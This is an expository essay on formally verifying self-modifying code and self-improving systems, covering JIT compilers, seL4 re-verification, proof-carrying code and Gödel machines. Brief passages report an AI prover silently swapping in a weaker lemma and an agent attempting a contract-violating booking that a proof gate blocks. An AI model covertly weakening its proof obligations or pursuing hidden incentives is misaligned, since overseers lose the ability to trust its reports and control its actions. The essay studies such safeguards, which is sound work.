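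A program can also change part of an instruction. The x86 instruction B8 05 00 00 00 puts 5 in eax, and if the program overwrites the second byte with 07, the instruction puts 7 there instead. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents a way to prove arbitrary properties of real code that does this. It extends Picinæ, which Hamlen, Fisher and Lundquist built for proofs about machine code whose source is missing (*Source-free, Machine-checked Validation of Native Code in Coq*). Buzzetti's intended application is hot patchers, which repair a program without restarting it. The evidence is still thin, since the work is a student competition poster that verifies one toy program and only sketches a realistic hot patcher.

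All this work requires somebody to describe in advance what code may appear. That is feasible for a hot patcher, because engineers know which patches they intend to apply.

### Betting on the next input

The JIT compilers in web browsers and Java systems record how a program behaves as it runs and compile code that assumes it will keep behaving that way. Suppose a function returns x times y, and x has been 2 in every call so far. The JIT can compile a version that checks whether x is 2 and, if so, returns y + y. If x is 3 in a later call, the check fails and the JIT has to return to the original function. This fallback, called deoptimization, may happen halfway through a call. The compiled code keeps its values in its own format, so the JIT must reconstruct the state the interpreter would have had at that point and continue from there.

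In *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2023) verified a model JIT compiler with this fallback. It switches between interpreting a program and running machine code that it generates during execution. They proved in Coq that the JIT does only what the source program could have done.

They generate the machine code with the back end of CompCert and reuse its correctness proof unchanged. That proof is also a simulation, with an extra safeguard for optimisations that delete instructions. After such an optimisation, a source step may correspond to no machine step, so a source program that runs forever could appear to match machine code that does nothing. To rule this out, the proof requires a quantity that decreases at every source step with no matching machine step and can't decrease forever.

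The proof does not cover the whole compiler. The compiler takes programs that already contain the bets, although Barrière and colleagues had worked on inserting them in 2021. A few routines, such as the one that installs bytes in executable memory, are written in C and have a specification but no proof. The proof also stops at assembly language, a readable form of machine code, and assumes that another program correctly turns it into bytes. Myreen's proof covers the bytes and the cache, but for a much simpler compiler.

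Barrière and colleagues deliberately did not verify the profiler, which decides which functions to compile and when. Their theorem holds for any profiler, because a bad choice can make the program slower but can't make it wrong. A neural network could therefore do this job without weakening the guarantee, provided that it always returned an answer.

### Every snippet a browser could generate

JavaScript is harder, because even reading the length of an array can involve a long search for what "length" means for that object. After searching once, Firefox generates a stub, a snippet of machine code that handles similar objects quickly. The stub begins with guards, which check that the object is of the expected kind. If a guard is missing or too weak, the stub may read memory that belongs to something else.

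Firefox had such a bug from July 2020 to January 2021. In one mode, the generator emitted a guard that checked only whether the object had the standard length property of a typed array, which is an array of raw numbers. An attacker could create an ordinary object that inherited this property but took up less memory, and the stub would read past the end of the object. Bugs like this had been hard to find with automated testing because the faulty stub appeared only in unusual circumstances.

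In *Icarus*, Smith, Sharma and colleagues (2024) check all of a generator's possible stubs at once. They build a single program with two phases. The first phase runs the generator on unknown inputs and collects the instructions it emits. The second interprets those instructions and tests a safety condition before each risky operation. An automated solver explores every path through the program. If no path violates a condition, every stub the generator could produce is safe.

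The first attempt ran for a month without producing an answer. With 10 kinds of instruction and stubs of up to 25 instructions, there are about 10^25 possible sequences, nearly all of which the generator would never emit. So Icarus first uses the generator's code to determine which instructions can follow which. For the array example, this left about ten sequences, and the solver found the bug in 12 seconds and verified the repaired generator in 7 seconds.

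Smith and colleagues rewrote and verified 21 of Firefox's 270 stub generators. They also reproduced six past security bugs, and Icarus caught all six and verified the repairs. The guarantee covers properties such as memory bounds and object types. This is narrower than semantic preservation, so a stub that safely computed the wrong answer could still pass. The trusted base includes Icarus itself and a hand-written description of what each low-level instruction does. If the solver can't find an invariant for a loop, it checks the loop only up to a set number of iterations, though this didn't happen with any of the generators they tested.

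The Linux kernel also has JIT compilers, which translate BPF programs, the small extensions that the eBPF verifier admits, into instructions for each type of processor. The verifier checks a program before translation, so a faulty JIT can turn a program that passed into one that harms the kernel.

Nelson (2025), in *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation*, reports that simple checkers found 15 new bugs in the JITs for two processor families. He and others then built Jitterbug, a framework with a full specification of what a correct BPF JIT does. In *Specification and verification in the field*, Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020) report using it to find another 16 bugs in five JITs already in use, such as wrong results for some right shifts by 0 in the Arm JIT. They also used Jitterbug to write and verify a new JIT for 32-bit RISC-V processors,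 and Linux maintainers accepted both the new compiler and the fixes.

Jitterbug uses a solver for its proofs, so developers don't have to write them by hand, but they must keep the code simple enough for the solver. The rest of the kernel is not verified, so the guarantee holds only if no other part of it overwrites the JIT's output.

### Compilers that compile themselves

A JIT compiler changes the program it runs, but not itself. Many ordinary compilers do process themselves, because they are written in the language they compile and developers use one version to build the next. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on verified compilers, argued in 2026 that this is a limited form of recursive self-improvement and that a single proof can cover all of it.

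Let S be the source text of the compiler, and let B0 be a first executable version of it. B0 compiles S to produce B1, then B1 compiles S to produce B2, and so on. The argument is an induction:

1. Somebody has proved that S describes a compiler that preserves semantics.
2. B0 behaves as S describes.
3. Suppose one executable in the chain behaves as S describes. It then preserves the semantics of whatever it compiles. When it compiles S, the result is an executable that behaves as S describes.

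Every executable in the chain is therefore a correct compiler. Self-compilation needs no special proof, because the compiler's correctness theorem applies to the compiler as it does to any other program.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, is the best-known compiler for which this has been done. Its developers handled step 2 by running the first compilation inside a proof assistant. CompCert can't compile itself because it compiles C but is written in Coq's language.

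The induction works because each compiler binary computes the same function as the one before it. B1 may be faster than B0 because it has been through the optimiser. But if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, B1 and B2 are identical byte for byte, so all the improvement comes in the first round.

To go further, somebody has to change S, for example by adding an optimisation. Suppose the new version replaces division by 2 with a binary right shift, which is usually faster. For −3, division that rounds towards zero gives −1, while the usual shift for signed numbers gives −2. The old compiler will translate this faulty new compiler correctly, and the resulting executable will mistranslate programs. The old theorem guarantees that the new executable matches its source, but somebody must still prove that the new source describes a correct compiler. Some compilers avoid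 a proof about the optimiser by emitting a proof with each run.

A compiler could improve itself repeatedly with only a single proof. It would search through many equivalent versions of a program for the fastest, using only transformations that have been proved correct. Applied to its own code, it could produce a faster copy of itself, which would examine more versions within the same time limit and might find a still faster one. The proof needs to cover only the transformations, however the search chooses among them. The improvement stops when the compiler has found the best version that those transformations can reach.

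### What the method needs, and what an AI system has

**A fixed generator.** All these proofs start from a generator whose code an engineer can study and which stays the same while it runs. Myreen's invariant explicitly requires this. A language model that writes code is also fixed between training runs, but it has no short list of templates and can produce any text. Today's models sometimes write faulty programs, so the theorem one would want, that every program they write is correct, is false. Self-improvement adds Yampolskiy's problem that an old proof doesn't cover a changed program. Self-compilation avoids this problem because each new compiler computes the same function as the old one, whereas people improve an AI system to make it compute a different function.

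An AI system can still meet the condition if it only chooses which changes to make and another component writes the code. In the design that Barrière and colleagues verified, an untrusted profiler makes the choices and a compiler that has been proved correct produces the code. A neural network could likewise guide the search in a self-compiling compiler. The network could change any number of times without invalidating the proof, which covers only the fixed set of transformations. However, the system could make only the changes that those transformations allow.

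**One specification for all outputs.** In a compiler, each source program serves as the specification of its own translation, so engineers need to write only one general statement of correctness. The same is true when an AI system rewrites the code that runs its neural network to make it faster, since the old code defines what the new code should compute. However, reordering additions on a computer can change the last digits of the result, so someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable. A version meant to reason better has no old program to match. For that case, Icarus's approach is more promising because memory safety has the same definition whatever a program is for, but a proof of memory safety would not show whether the new version reasons well.

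**An accurate machine model.** Myreen's theorem depends on his description of x86 instructions, which he and colleagues had tested extensively against real processors. It covers one sequence of instructions at a time. Morse and Kozsik argue that timing and parallel execution also matter on real processors. AI systems run on hardware that performs thousands of operations in parallel, so a comparable model would be larger, though it would still describe a machine that people designed. A specification about an agent's effects on people or markets would also need a model of those, and nobody has one accurate enough for a proof.

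Chlipala proposes to test verified self-improvement on a compiler that can compile itself, that searches for better programs using large-scale parallel computing, and whose proof covers more than the correctness of its output. He includes the last requirement because semantic preservation leaves the compiler free to choose among many correct outputs. If several companies share a compilation server, it could choose between two correct translations of one company's program based on another company's secret code, and anyone who saw the choice would learn something about that code. The time the server takes could also reveal secrets.

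His remedy is to define a set of acceptable functions, each of which determines the output completely without using any secrets, and to let the system choose one. The system may find a function that its designers never thought of, but its behaviour then stays within limits they have approved. This would be a demanding test of the generator and the machine model but a much easier one of the specification, since Chlipala chose compilers partly because everyone already agrees on what a correct one does.

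## Proving each new version again

Adding a feature changes what a kernel is meant to do, so no theorem about a generator can guarantee in advance that the result is correct. Programmers have to prove the new version correct. Yampolskiy suspects that this is easier than starting from scratch. Experience with the seL4 kernel mostly supports his view, although one small change took about a person-year to verify again.

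### Which parts of a proof survive

A large proof consists of many lemmas, which are intermediate results that later steps use. A lemma about arithmetic remains valid after any change to the program. A lemma about a function remains valid if the function and everything else the lemma relies on stay the same. To limit what each lemma relies on, verification engineers give each function a contract, made up of a precondition that callers must ensure and a postcondition that the function then ensures. A proof about a caller may use the function's contract but not its code.

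For example, a program might fill the 16-entry buffer in order and go back to entry 0 after entry 15. The variable `pos` holds the next position.

```
next(i):
    requires 0 <= i <= 15
    ensures  0 <= result <= 15
    if i = 15: return 0
    return i + 1

append(v):
    requires 0 <= pos <= 15
    ensures  0 <= pos <= 15
    buffer[pos] = v
    pos = next(pos)
```

The proof of `append` uses the precondition of `append` to show that the write stays inside the buffer, and the contract of `next` to show that the new `pos` is in range. Suppose a programmer replaces the body of `next` with `return (i + 1) mod 16`. The remainder lies between 0 and 15, so the new body meets the contract, and the proof of `append` still holds without being rechecked. It would hold even for `(i + 5) mod 16`, which fills the entries in a different order, because the contract doesn't specify an order.

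Suppose `next` should return 16 instead of 0 after entry 15, to signal that the buffer is full. Only one number in the code changes, but the contract of `next` must now allow 16, and `append` can no longer guarantee that it leaves `pos` at 15 or below. If the precondition of `append` also allows 16, its write becomes unsafe, so it needs a range check. Any other function that uses `buffer[pos]` has the same problem. Every proof that relied on the invariant 0 ≤ `pos` ≤ 15 must be rechecked.

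In a program with 50 functions and 20 invariants, the proof includes 1,000 facts of the form "this function preserves this invariant". If one function is rewritten and still meets its contract, only the 20 facts about that function need to be proved again. Replacing an invariant requires proving 50 new facts, one for each function, and may also invalidate the proofs of other invariants that relied on the old one.

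A recorded proof can break even though the lemma is still true. Engineers usually write proofs as scripts, which are lists of commands for the proof assistant, and a script may refer to an assumption by a name that has since changed. Fixing such scripts is part of what engineers call proof repair, and some of it can be automated. In 2018, Talia Ringer and colleagues built a tool that takes a proof that a person has repaired and extracts a fix for others that broke in the same way.

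### Proving that nothing else changed

When nobody has a full specification but the old version has worked well, programmers can use regression verification to prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one, or that it differs only where they intended. For inputs 0 to 15, `(i + 1) mod 16` gives the same results as the original `next`. The new program therefore keeps every property of the old one's outputs, including the order of filling, which the contract left out. Equivalence also preserves any mistakes in the old version. For the version that returns 16, programmers would need to prove that it agrees with the original on inputs 0 to 14.

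Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman, who developed the method in the late 2000s, compare two versions function by function, starting with functions that call no others. Once they have proved a pair equivalent, they treat both as the same unknown function when they compare the callers. For a function that calls itself, they assume that the inner calls agree and prove that the outer calls then agree. The amount of work depends mainly on how much the code has changed. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so a tool that checks it must sometimes give no answer.

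seL4 has a proof of this kind for its fastpath, a short route through the kernel for the most common messages between programs. The fastpath does the same work as the general route in a different order. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how they split each route into three parts. One part touches only the registers of the sender and receiver, another only the scheduler's data, and the last everything else. They then proved the matching parts equivalent. The two main functions have only 287 lines of code, but the whole fastpath proof took about five person-months. It also exposed a few defects in rare cases, which the team had to fix.

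### What changes have cost seL4

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 are verified, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it. The proof is about 200,000 lines long. Klein and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. After each change to the code, an automated suite rechecks all the proofs and identifies the parts that need repair.

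They also report what it cost to build and re-verify particular changes:

| Change | Effort to build | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that batches existing ones | 1 day | Under 0.25 person-months |
| Scheduler redesign with a new kernel-wide invariant | Not given | 9 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
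| Reply capabilities | Not given | About 1 person-year |

The size of a code change is a poor guide to the effort needed to re-verify the system. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces changed about 12 per cent of the existing design code and added another 37 per cent, and re-verification took effort equal to 32 per cent of that already spent on proofs. Reply capabilities affected less than 5 per cent of the code but required effort equal to 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

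Invariants explain much of the difference. A capability is a token that lets a program use a particular kernel object, and a reply capability lets the receiver of a message answer it once. The kernel creates reply capabilities as needed and deletes them right after use. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many preconditions, and before this change it happened only in carefully restricted places. Some of the preconditions were false on the new code paths, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel, as with the version of `next` that returns 16. The larger addition brought many new invariants that the whole kernel had to preserve, but it left the old ones mostly unchanged.

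These figures come from one project, and one of its developers wrote on the seL4 mailing list that predicting how much effort the next proof will take is "a bit of a black art". The work may also get harder as systems grow. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large verified systems in which proof size grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If that holds generally, a specification twice as long needs a proof about four times as long.

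Fixing implementation bugs is one of the most common reasons to change ordinary software, but Klein and colleagues say that verified code no longer needs such changes. That would offset some of the work of proving each new version again.

### Changing a program while it runs

Restarting a kernel interrupts everything that depends on it, so some systems replace code in a program that is still running. Proofs of the old and new versions are then not enough. Suppose that in version 2 of the buffer program, `pos` counts all the values the program has ever received, `next` adds 1, and `append` writes to entry `pos mod 16`. Each verified version stays within the buffer. But if an updater replaces `next` while the old `append` is still in use, `pos` will reach 16 and `append` will write past the end, because the new `next` does not meet the contract the old `append` relies on.

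The updater also has to convert the program's state, the data it holds in memory. In version 1, `pos` is 3 after 3, 19 or 35 values, so a converter can't recover the true count from it. If 19 values have arrived and the converter keeps the 3, version 2 will write safely but always report 16 too few values.

In 1996, Deepak Gupta, Pankaj Jalote and Gautam Barua formally defined an update as valid if the process is certain to reach, in finite time, a state that the new version could have reached on its own. This guarantees less than a user might want, because an update that leaves the wrong count can still be valid. After another 13 values, the memory looks exactly as if version 2 had started afresh and received 16.

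They also proved that no algorithm can decide validity for every update. Suppose the converter sets a flag that the new version never sets itself. If the flag is on, the new version runs some program m, then clears the flag and starts afresh. The process returns to an ordinary state if and only if m halts, so an algorithm that decided validity would solve the halting problem. The parity argument applies here as well, because the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular update is valid.

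Systems for live updating make such proofs manageable by restricting when an update can happen. Many let the programmer choose the update points, such as the top of the main loop, where no request is half finished. In 2005, Gareth Stoyle and colleagues designed a check that rejects an update if running code might still use data in the old format. Christopher Hayden and colleagues (2012) merged the old version, the converter and the new version into a single program that can switch at any permitted point, and applied ordinary verification tools to it.

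If the updater replaces both buffer functions together between calls to `append`, three facts are enough for memory safety:

- Version 1 keeps `pos` between 0 and 15.
- The converter turns any such value into a whole number that is not negative.
- From any such number, version 2 stays within the buffer.

Whenever a system keeps its memory across an update, the induction for a sound update gate needs a fact like the second one. An AI agent can conveniently switch versions between tasks. But part of its state is notes in ordinary language, and nobody has an invariant for how a new model will interpret an old model's notes.

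### When AI writes the proofs

The seL4 costs above date from before language models could write proofs. Early tests of these models on the kernel's own lemmas gave modest results. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was GPT-4's 27.06 per cent, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of theorems. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that success rates on the middle-level lemmas of large systems often remain below 30 per cent, and that performance falls sharply where proofs depend heavily on one another. General reasoning models can also misuse project-specific tools. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two of them correctly identified the project as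 seL4 but misapplied `wp`, a proof command that its engineers use constantly.

Newer systems are agents that run the checker, read the errors and try again. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) found that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 per cent of 423 verification tasks in Lean when it had up to 50 calls for each. The tasks come from a benchmark and don't require updating an existing proof. The evidence for real software is mostly experience reports, which have no control group and probably over-represent successful projects.

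*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to verify a stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in the language of the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq). The stage gives each intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes y = g(x) followed by f(y). Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related stage, and the model used that proof as a template. It produced about 7,800 lines in about 96 hours, compared with 5,300 lines for the human proof. People guided and reviewed the work and made two small manual fixes near the end, but nobody logged the hours they spent. The model had stalled in an earlier attempt to finish a proof that a person had abandoned. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

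The largest result so far is the verification of a whole kernel, xv6, a small Unix-like system used in teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified it with the help of Claude Code in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They took 102 days, including building their framework, and found 11 bugs in the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. They designed the overall plan themselves, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of kernel code, compared with about 23 for seL4.

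Dividing seL4's 20 person-years by 102 days doesn't give a fair measure of the speed-up, because the xv6 team could build on two decades of better tools. Their proof covers several processor cores running at once, down to individual memory accesses, but it doesn't show that the kernel keeps making progress or that one process can't leak data to another. xv6's programmers did not write it with verification in mind. That weakens the claim that people can only prove a program correct if they worked out why it works while writing it, although a kernel meant for students is presumably clearer than most.

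*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents helped port CompCert to Lean in six weeks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes agents writing and verifying security software, estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell roughly 20- to 40-fold.

These projects mostly produced new proofs or moved existing ones to a new system. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes maintaining an existing proof. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory another program no longer needs. It groups objects by age and can collect the young ones without examining all the old ones. Its proof relied on the invariant that no old object points to a younger one, which held as long as programs could not alter an object after creating it.

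The developers then extended the collector to programs that can change existing objects. An old object may now hold the only pointer to a young one, and a collector that skips the old object would free memory still in use. The new collector therefore records pointers from old objects to younger ones. OpenAI's Codex proposed a new invariant, that the record contains every such pointer, and Wang judged it to be the right one. Repairing the proofs took 12 days, 415 human prompts and about 59 hours of active work by the agent, in addition to earlier human work on the new design.

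Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still assumed the old invariant. The proof was valid, but the guarantee for the C code did not cover the programs that the developers had extended the collector to handle. The mistake came from the earlier proof, not from Codex, and no proof checker could have detected it.

Other errors got past the checker because they were in the choice of what to prove. When Paraskevopoulou's model could not prove one statement, it silently substituted a weaker one. The change was noticed only when the top-level theorem required the original. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys, and the checker still accepted every proof. The program completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure connections, and then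 failed on the first encrypted packet.

A top-level theorem that the agent can't edit protects against weakened lemmas, because they are no longer enough to prove it. It doesn't protect against an outdated assumption in the theorem itself or a requirement that nobody wrote down. So even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to review specifications, and they would have to do so repeatedly for an AI system that kept adding new abilities to itself.

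### Waiting for the verdict

An agent can often change code much faster than it can prove the result correct. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes building a compiler in Lean with Claude Code. The agent spent the overwhelming majority of its time searching for proofs and, by comparison, almost none writing the optimisations and running the tests. A single false invariant led to the repair Wang describes, which took 12 days even with an agent's help.

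The old version can run safely while the search for a proof of the new one continues, but it lacks the new version's improvements. The seL4 developers try out changes in an experimental branch and discuss them with the verification team before moving them into the main kernel. In 2014, their fastest unverified code passed a message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified code took 227.

Self-improvement would make this delay matter more. Suppose a system produces a new version every hour and each proof takes five hours. With one proof at a time, it can verify only every fifth version. Skipping versions is safe because a proof of version 5 doesn't need proofs of versions 1 to 4, but larger changes between verified versions leave less of the old proof to reuse. Running five proofs in parallel would cover every version, but each proof would finish five hours after its version was produced.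 A company in a hurry might want to run each version before its proof is ready. An update gate prevents this by holding each version back until it has been verified. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same rule to the individual actions of an AI agent.

With such a gate, engineers could re-prove much of the ordinary code around a model, such as the program that decides which files an agent may open. An agent that edits this code leaves functions with contracts, just as a programmer does, and the specification can stay the same. Retraining the model, however, can change billions of weights at once, and no group of them has a contract on which the rest of the network relies. A proof that ignores the weights, like the one for an output clipped between 0 and 1, still holds after retraining. But if a proof depends on the old weights, there is no obvious part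 of it that engineers could keep, so they need other methods to bound or test what the retrained network does.

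## Requiring a proof with each update

A phone's owner can't prove a new operating system correct, and the operator of an AI system that writes its own updates may not be able to prove those correct either. Both could instead require each update to come with a proof. Proof-carrying code comes with a formal proof that a small checker can verify before the code runs, so whoever wants the change has to find the proof.

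### From policy to verdict

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating-system kernel can accept machine code from an untrusted program. The kernel is the host, and whoever sends the code is the supplier.

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition (what the host guarantees when it starts the code), the logical rules that proofs may use, and a procedure that computes a condition from any piece of code. If the condition is true, the code is safe.
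2. The supplier runs this procedure on its code and proves the resulting condition.
3. The supplier sends the code and the proof together.
4. The host computes the condition again from the code it received, and checks that the proof proves exactly that condition. If it does, the host runs the code.

In their example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has two words of memory, a tag followed by a data word eight bytes later. A program may install code that reads the program's entry, but the code may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The kernel puts the address of the tag in register r0. The precondition is therefore that r0 and r0 + 8 are readable addresses, and that r0 + 8 is also writable if the tag is not 0.

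The supplier's code adds 1 to the data word when the tag allows it. The procedure computes the condition backwards from the last instruction:

| Line | Instruction | What must hold before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Stop | Nothing |
| 6 | Store r0 at address r1 | r1 is writable |
| 5 | If r2 = 0, go to line 7 | If r2 is not 0, r1 is writable |
| 4 | Add 1 to r0 | The same |
| 3 | Load r2 from address r1 − 8 | r1 − 8 is readable; if the word there is not 0, r1 is writable |
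| 2 | Load r0 from address r0 + 8 | r0 + 8 is readable, and the conditions of line 3 hold |
| 1 | Set r1 to r0 + 8 | r0 + 8 is readable; r0 + 8 − 8 is readable; if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not 0, r0 + 8 is writable |

The supplier must show that the precondition implies the three conditions in line 1. The first is part of the precondition, and the other two follow from it because r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. This equality needs its own proof rule because register arithmetic wraps around at 2^64. Necula and Lee's software found the proof automatically, and the checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds.

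A general theorem guarantees that if the condition has a proof and the code starts in a state that meets the precondition, the code never makes a read or write that the policy forbids. The processor therefore doesn't have to check anything while the code runs.

### Why the supplier can be a stranger

If an attacker deletes line 5, which tests the tag, the host computes a stronger condition, that r0 + 8 is always writable. The old proof doesn't prove this, and no valid proof can, because the precondition doesn't allow the write when the tag is 0. If the attacker instead changes line 4 to add 2, the condition stays the same and the host accepts the code. The altered code still obeys the policy, which doesn't specify how much to add.

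Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that both sides compute the condition because the supplier has to prove it and the host has to be sure that the proof is about this code. The host's computation matters more when language models write the proofs. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models sometimes prove an easier statement instead, as Paraskevopoulou's did, but the host will reject such a proof if it has set the statement itself.

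Ciliberto and colleagues use the same safeguard in their gate for the actions of AI agents. In their example, a travel agency's agent has a contract that lets it book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. The gate forms the statement that the booking respects the contract. Because the statement is false, the agent can't prove it, and the booking doesn't happen, without the gate having to detect the agent's motive.

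A digital signature gives a weaker assurance than a proof, since it shows who sent the code. As Necula and Lee point out, somebody can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

Checking a proof takes little computation because the proof lists its steps and the checker examines each one once. A prover has to search for those steps. If ten rules could apply at every point, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 steps, and the checker examines only the one it receives. Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network packets an application wants. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no human help, while checking one took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C. Necula later used the same checker for a quite different policy by changing only its list of rules.

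Code with loops is harder because the supplier must also provide an invariant for each loop. Necula and Lee wrote theirs by hand. The host doesn't have to trust the invariants either, since the condition to be proved includes that each one holds when its loop starts and that every pass preserves it.

### A compiler that proves each run

A proof about a generator no longer applies once somebody changes the generator. Namjoshi and Xue, in *A Self-Certifying Compilation Framework for WebAssembly*, avoid this problem by making the compiler prove each translation. WebAssembly is a low-level language that all major browsers can run. Each time the compiler optimises a program, it emits the new version with a proof that the new version behaves like the old one, and a separate validator checks the proof.

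One of the optimisations is loop unrolling, which writes out the body of a loop twice so each pass does two rounds of work. If a loop adds up the numbers below N and N is even, the second copy doesn't need a test for whether the loop has finished. The proof matches points in the new program with points in the old one. The top of the new loop and the midpoint between the two copies both correspond to the top of the old loop, with all variables equal. The validator checks that every stretch of code from one matched point to the next keeps the variables equal. This is a simulation argument, like those for verified compilers, but it covers only one program.

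The compiler may still contain errors that other programs would expose. Namjoshi and Xue accept this, since a programmer mainly cares about the program being compiled. If the validator rejects an optimisation, the programmer can keep the unoptimised code.

This lower standard takes much less work to meet. For one standard transformation, an earlier team needed about a person-year and 10,000 lines of Coq to prove it correct for all programs. Namjoshi and Xue wrote their self-certifying version in three person-weeks. Generating proofs added less than 20 per cent to the compiler's running time. Checking the proofs can be slow, however, because each one produces many small lemmas that an automated solver has to prove.

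The compiler's developers could rewrite the optimiser every day, or replace it with a neural network, without having to prove the compiler correct again, because the guarantee depends only on the validator, its solver and the definition of WebAssembly. An AI system that speeds up the code running its own network could work this way.

### The Gödel machine

Most self-improvement is supposed to change what a system does, so the old version can't serve as the specification for the new one. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) instead proposes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorems of 1931 rely on formulas that refer to themselves.

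The machine begins with a problem solver, which acts in the world and collects rewards, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The searcher reasons from axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state;
- the machine's own initial program;
- what its designers know about the environment, including probabilities;
- the rewards, and the costs of acting and computing;
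- the utility to maximise, for example the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. Such a program can extend a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule or recording an observed part of the machine's state, so it can't insert an invalid step. The searcher works in rounds and gives each program a share of the time. A program with initial probability P gets up to 2^i × P steps in round i, so one with probability 1/8 gets 128 steps in round 10. The search succeeds when one of the programs proves the target theorem for some rewrite:

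utility of switching to the rewrite at time t > utility of continuing with the present program

The machine then switches to the new version. The utility covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, including any later rewrites by the new version, so a proof of the target theorem also takes those rewrites into account.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from the right-hand side of the inequality. Continuing with the present program includes continuing to search, so its value includes any better rewrite the search would find. Suppose the present program would earn 100 units of reward if it never changed, and a rewrite A would earn 110. If continuing is worth 115 on average because further search may find something better, the target theorem for A is false and the machine keeps looking. Making a proved rewrite is therefore better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls this "globally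 optimal", provided that the axioms are consistent. However, the comparison includes only what this particular searcher would find, and there may be a far better program that it would never reach.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, and one likely reason is that the target theorem is hard to prove when the environment is uncertain. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include probability theory, and that machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about uncertain environments. But those theorems start from assumptions about the environment that somebody has to supply. If the axioms of a system that answers legal questions allow clients and courts to behave in almost any way, hardly any rewrite will provably help. Narrower axioms could make a proof possible, but they may be wrong about real clients and courts, and the theorem then provides no assurance.

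The value of further search is equally hard to bound, because the proof has to limit what an open-ended search might discover. Schmidhuber points out that the machine needs to prove only which side of the inequality is larger. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the time it takes, since the new searcher will find whatever the old one would have found, only sooner. But this argument works because the new subroutine computes the same thing as the old one, a case compilers already handle, so it doesn't extend to a rewrite that changes how the machine plans.

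The search may also take far too long. A proof-writing program that takes 100 yes-or-no choices to specify has an initial probability of 2^−100, so the searcher may need about 10^30 times as many steps as that program would. The machine could reduce this factor by improving its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the improvement is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and that in some environments it could never prove any.

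### Proving safety and measuring improvement

A proof that an update keeps a property P can treat the environment as unknown input. Necula and Lee's proofs cover every packet that could arrive, so they need no statistics about network traffic. A filter's speed relative to other filters does depend on the traffic, and Necula and Lee measured it rather than trying to prove it. On 200,000 packets from a busy university network, their filters ran about ten times as fast as interpreted ones.

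A gate for self-improvement can likewise require a proof that each new version satisfies P and use measurements to judge whether the version is an improvement. (Statistical versions of the Gödel machine also judge improvement from samples.) Misleading measurements may then cause the gate to accept a worse version, as in the example from Moser and colleagues where the true score fell, but they can't cause it to accept a version that violates P.

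Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed rule that lets the machine switch after proving that the rewrite is no worse than continuing. This is still a comparison of expected utilities rather than a safety condition, and it requires the same axioms about the environment and the same limit on the value of further search.

### Safe updates that the gate refuses

Gumbau Mezquita objects, correctly, that a system under such a gate can't carry out safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity. The gate also refuses safe updates whose proofs are too complex. It is therefore incomplete, as every sound gate for a property of this kind must be if it judges programs as they are. It is still sound, because the old version keeps running when an update is refused.

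The supplier can often change the update so that it has a short proof. Necula and Lee suggest adding run-time checks where a proof is difficult. For example, there is no known safety proof for Pérez-Acle's program, which performs operation X only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the supplier adds a check that blocks X, much as the filter gate blocks "!", the proof becomes trivial.

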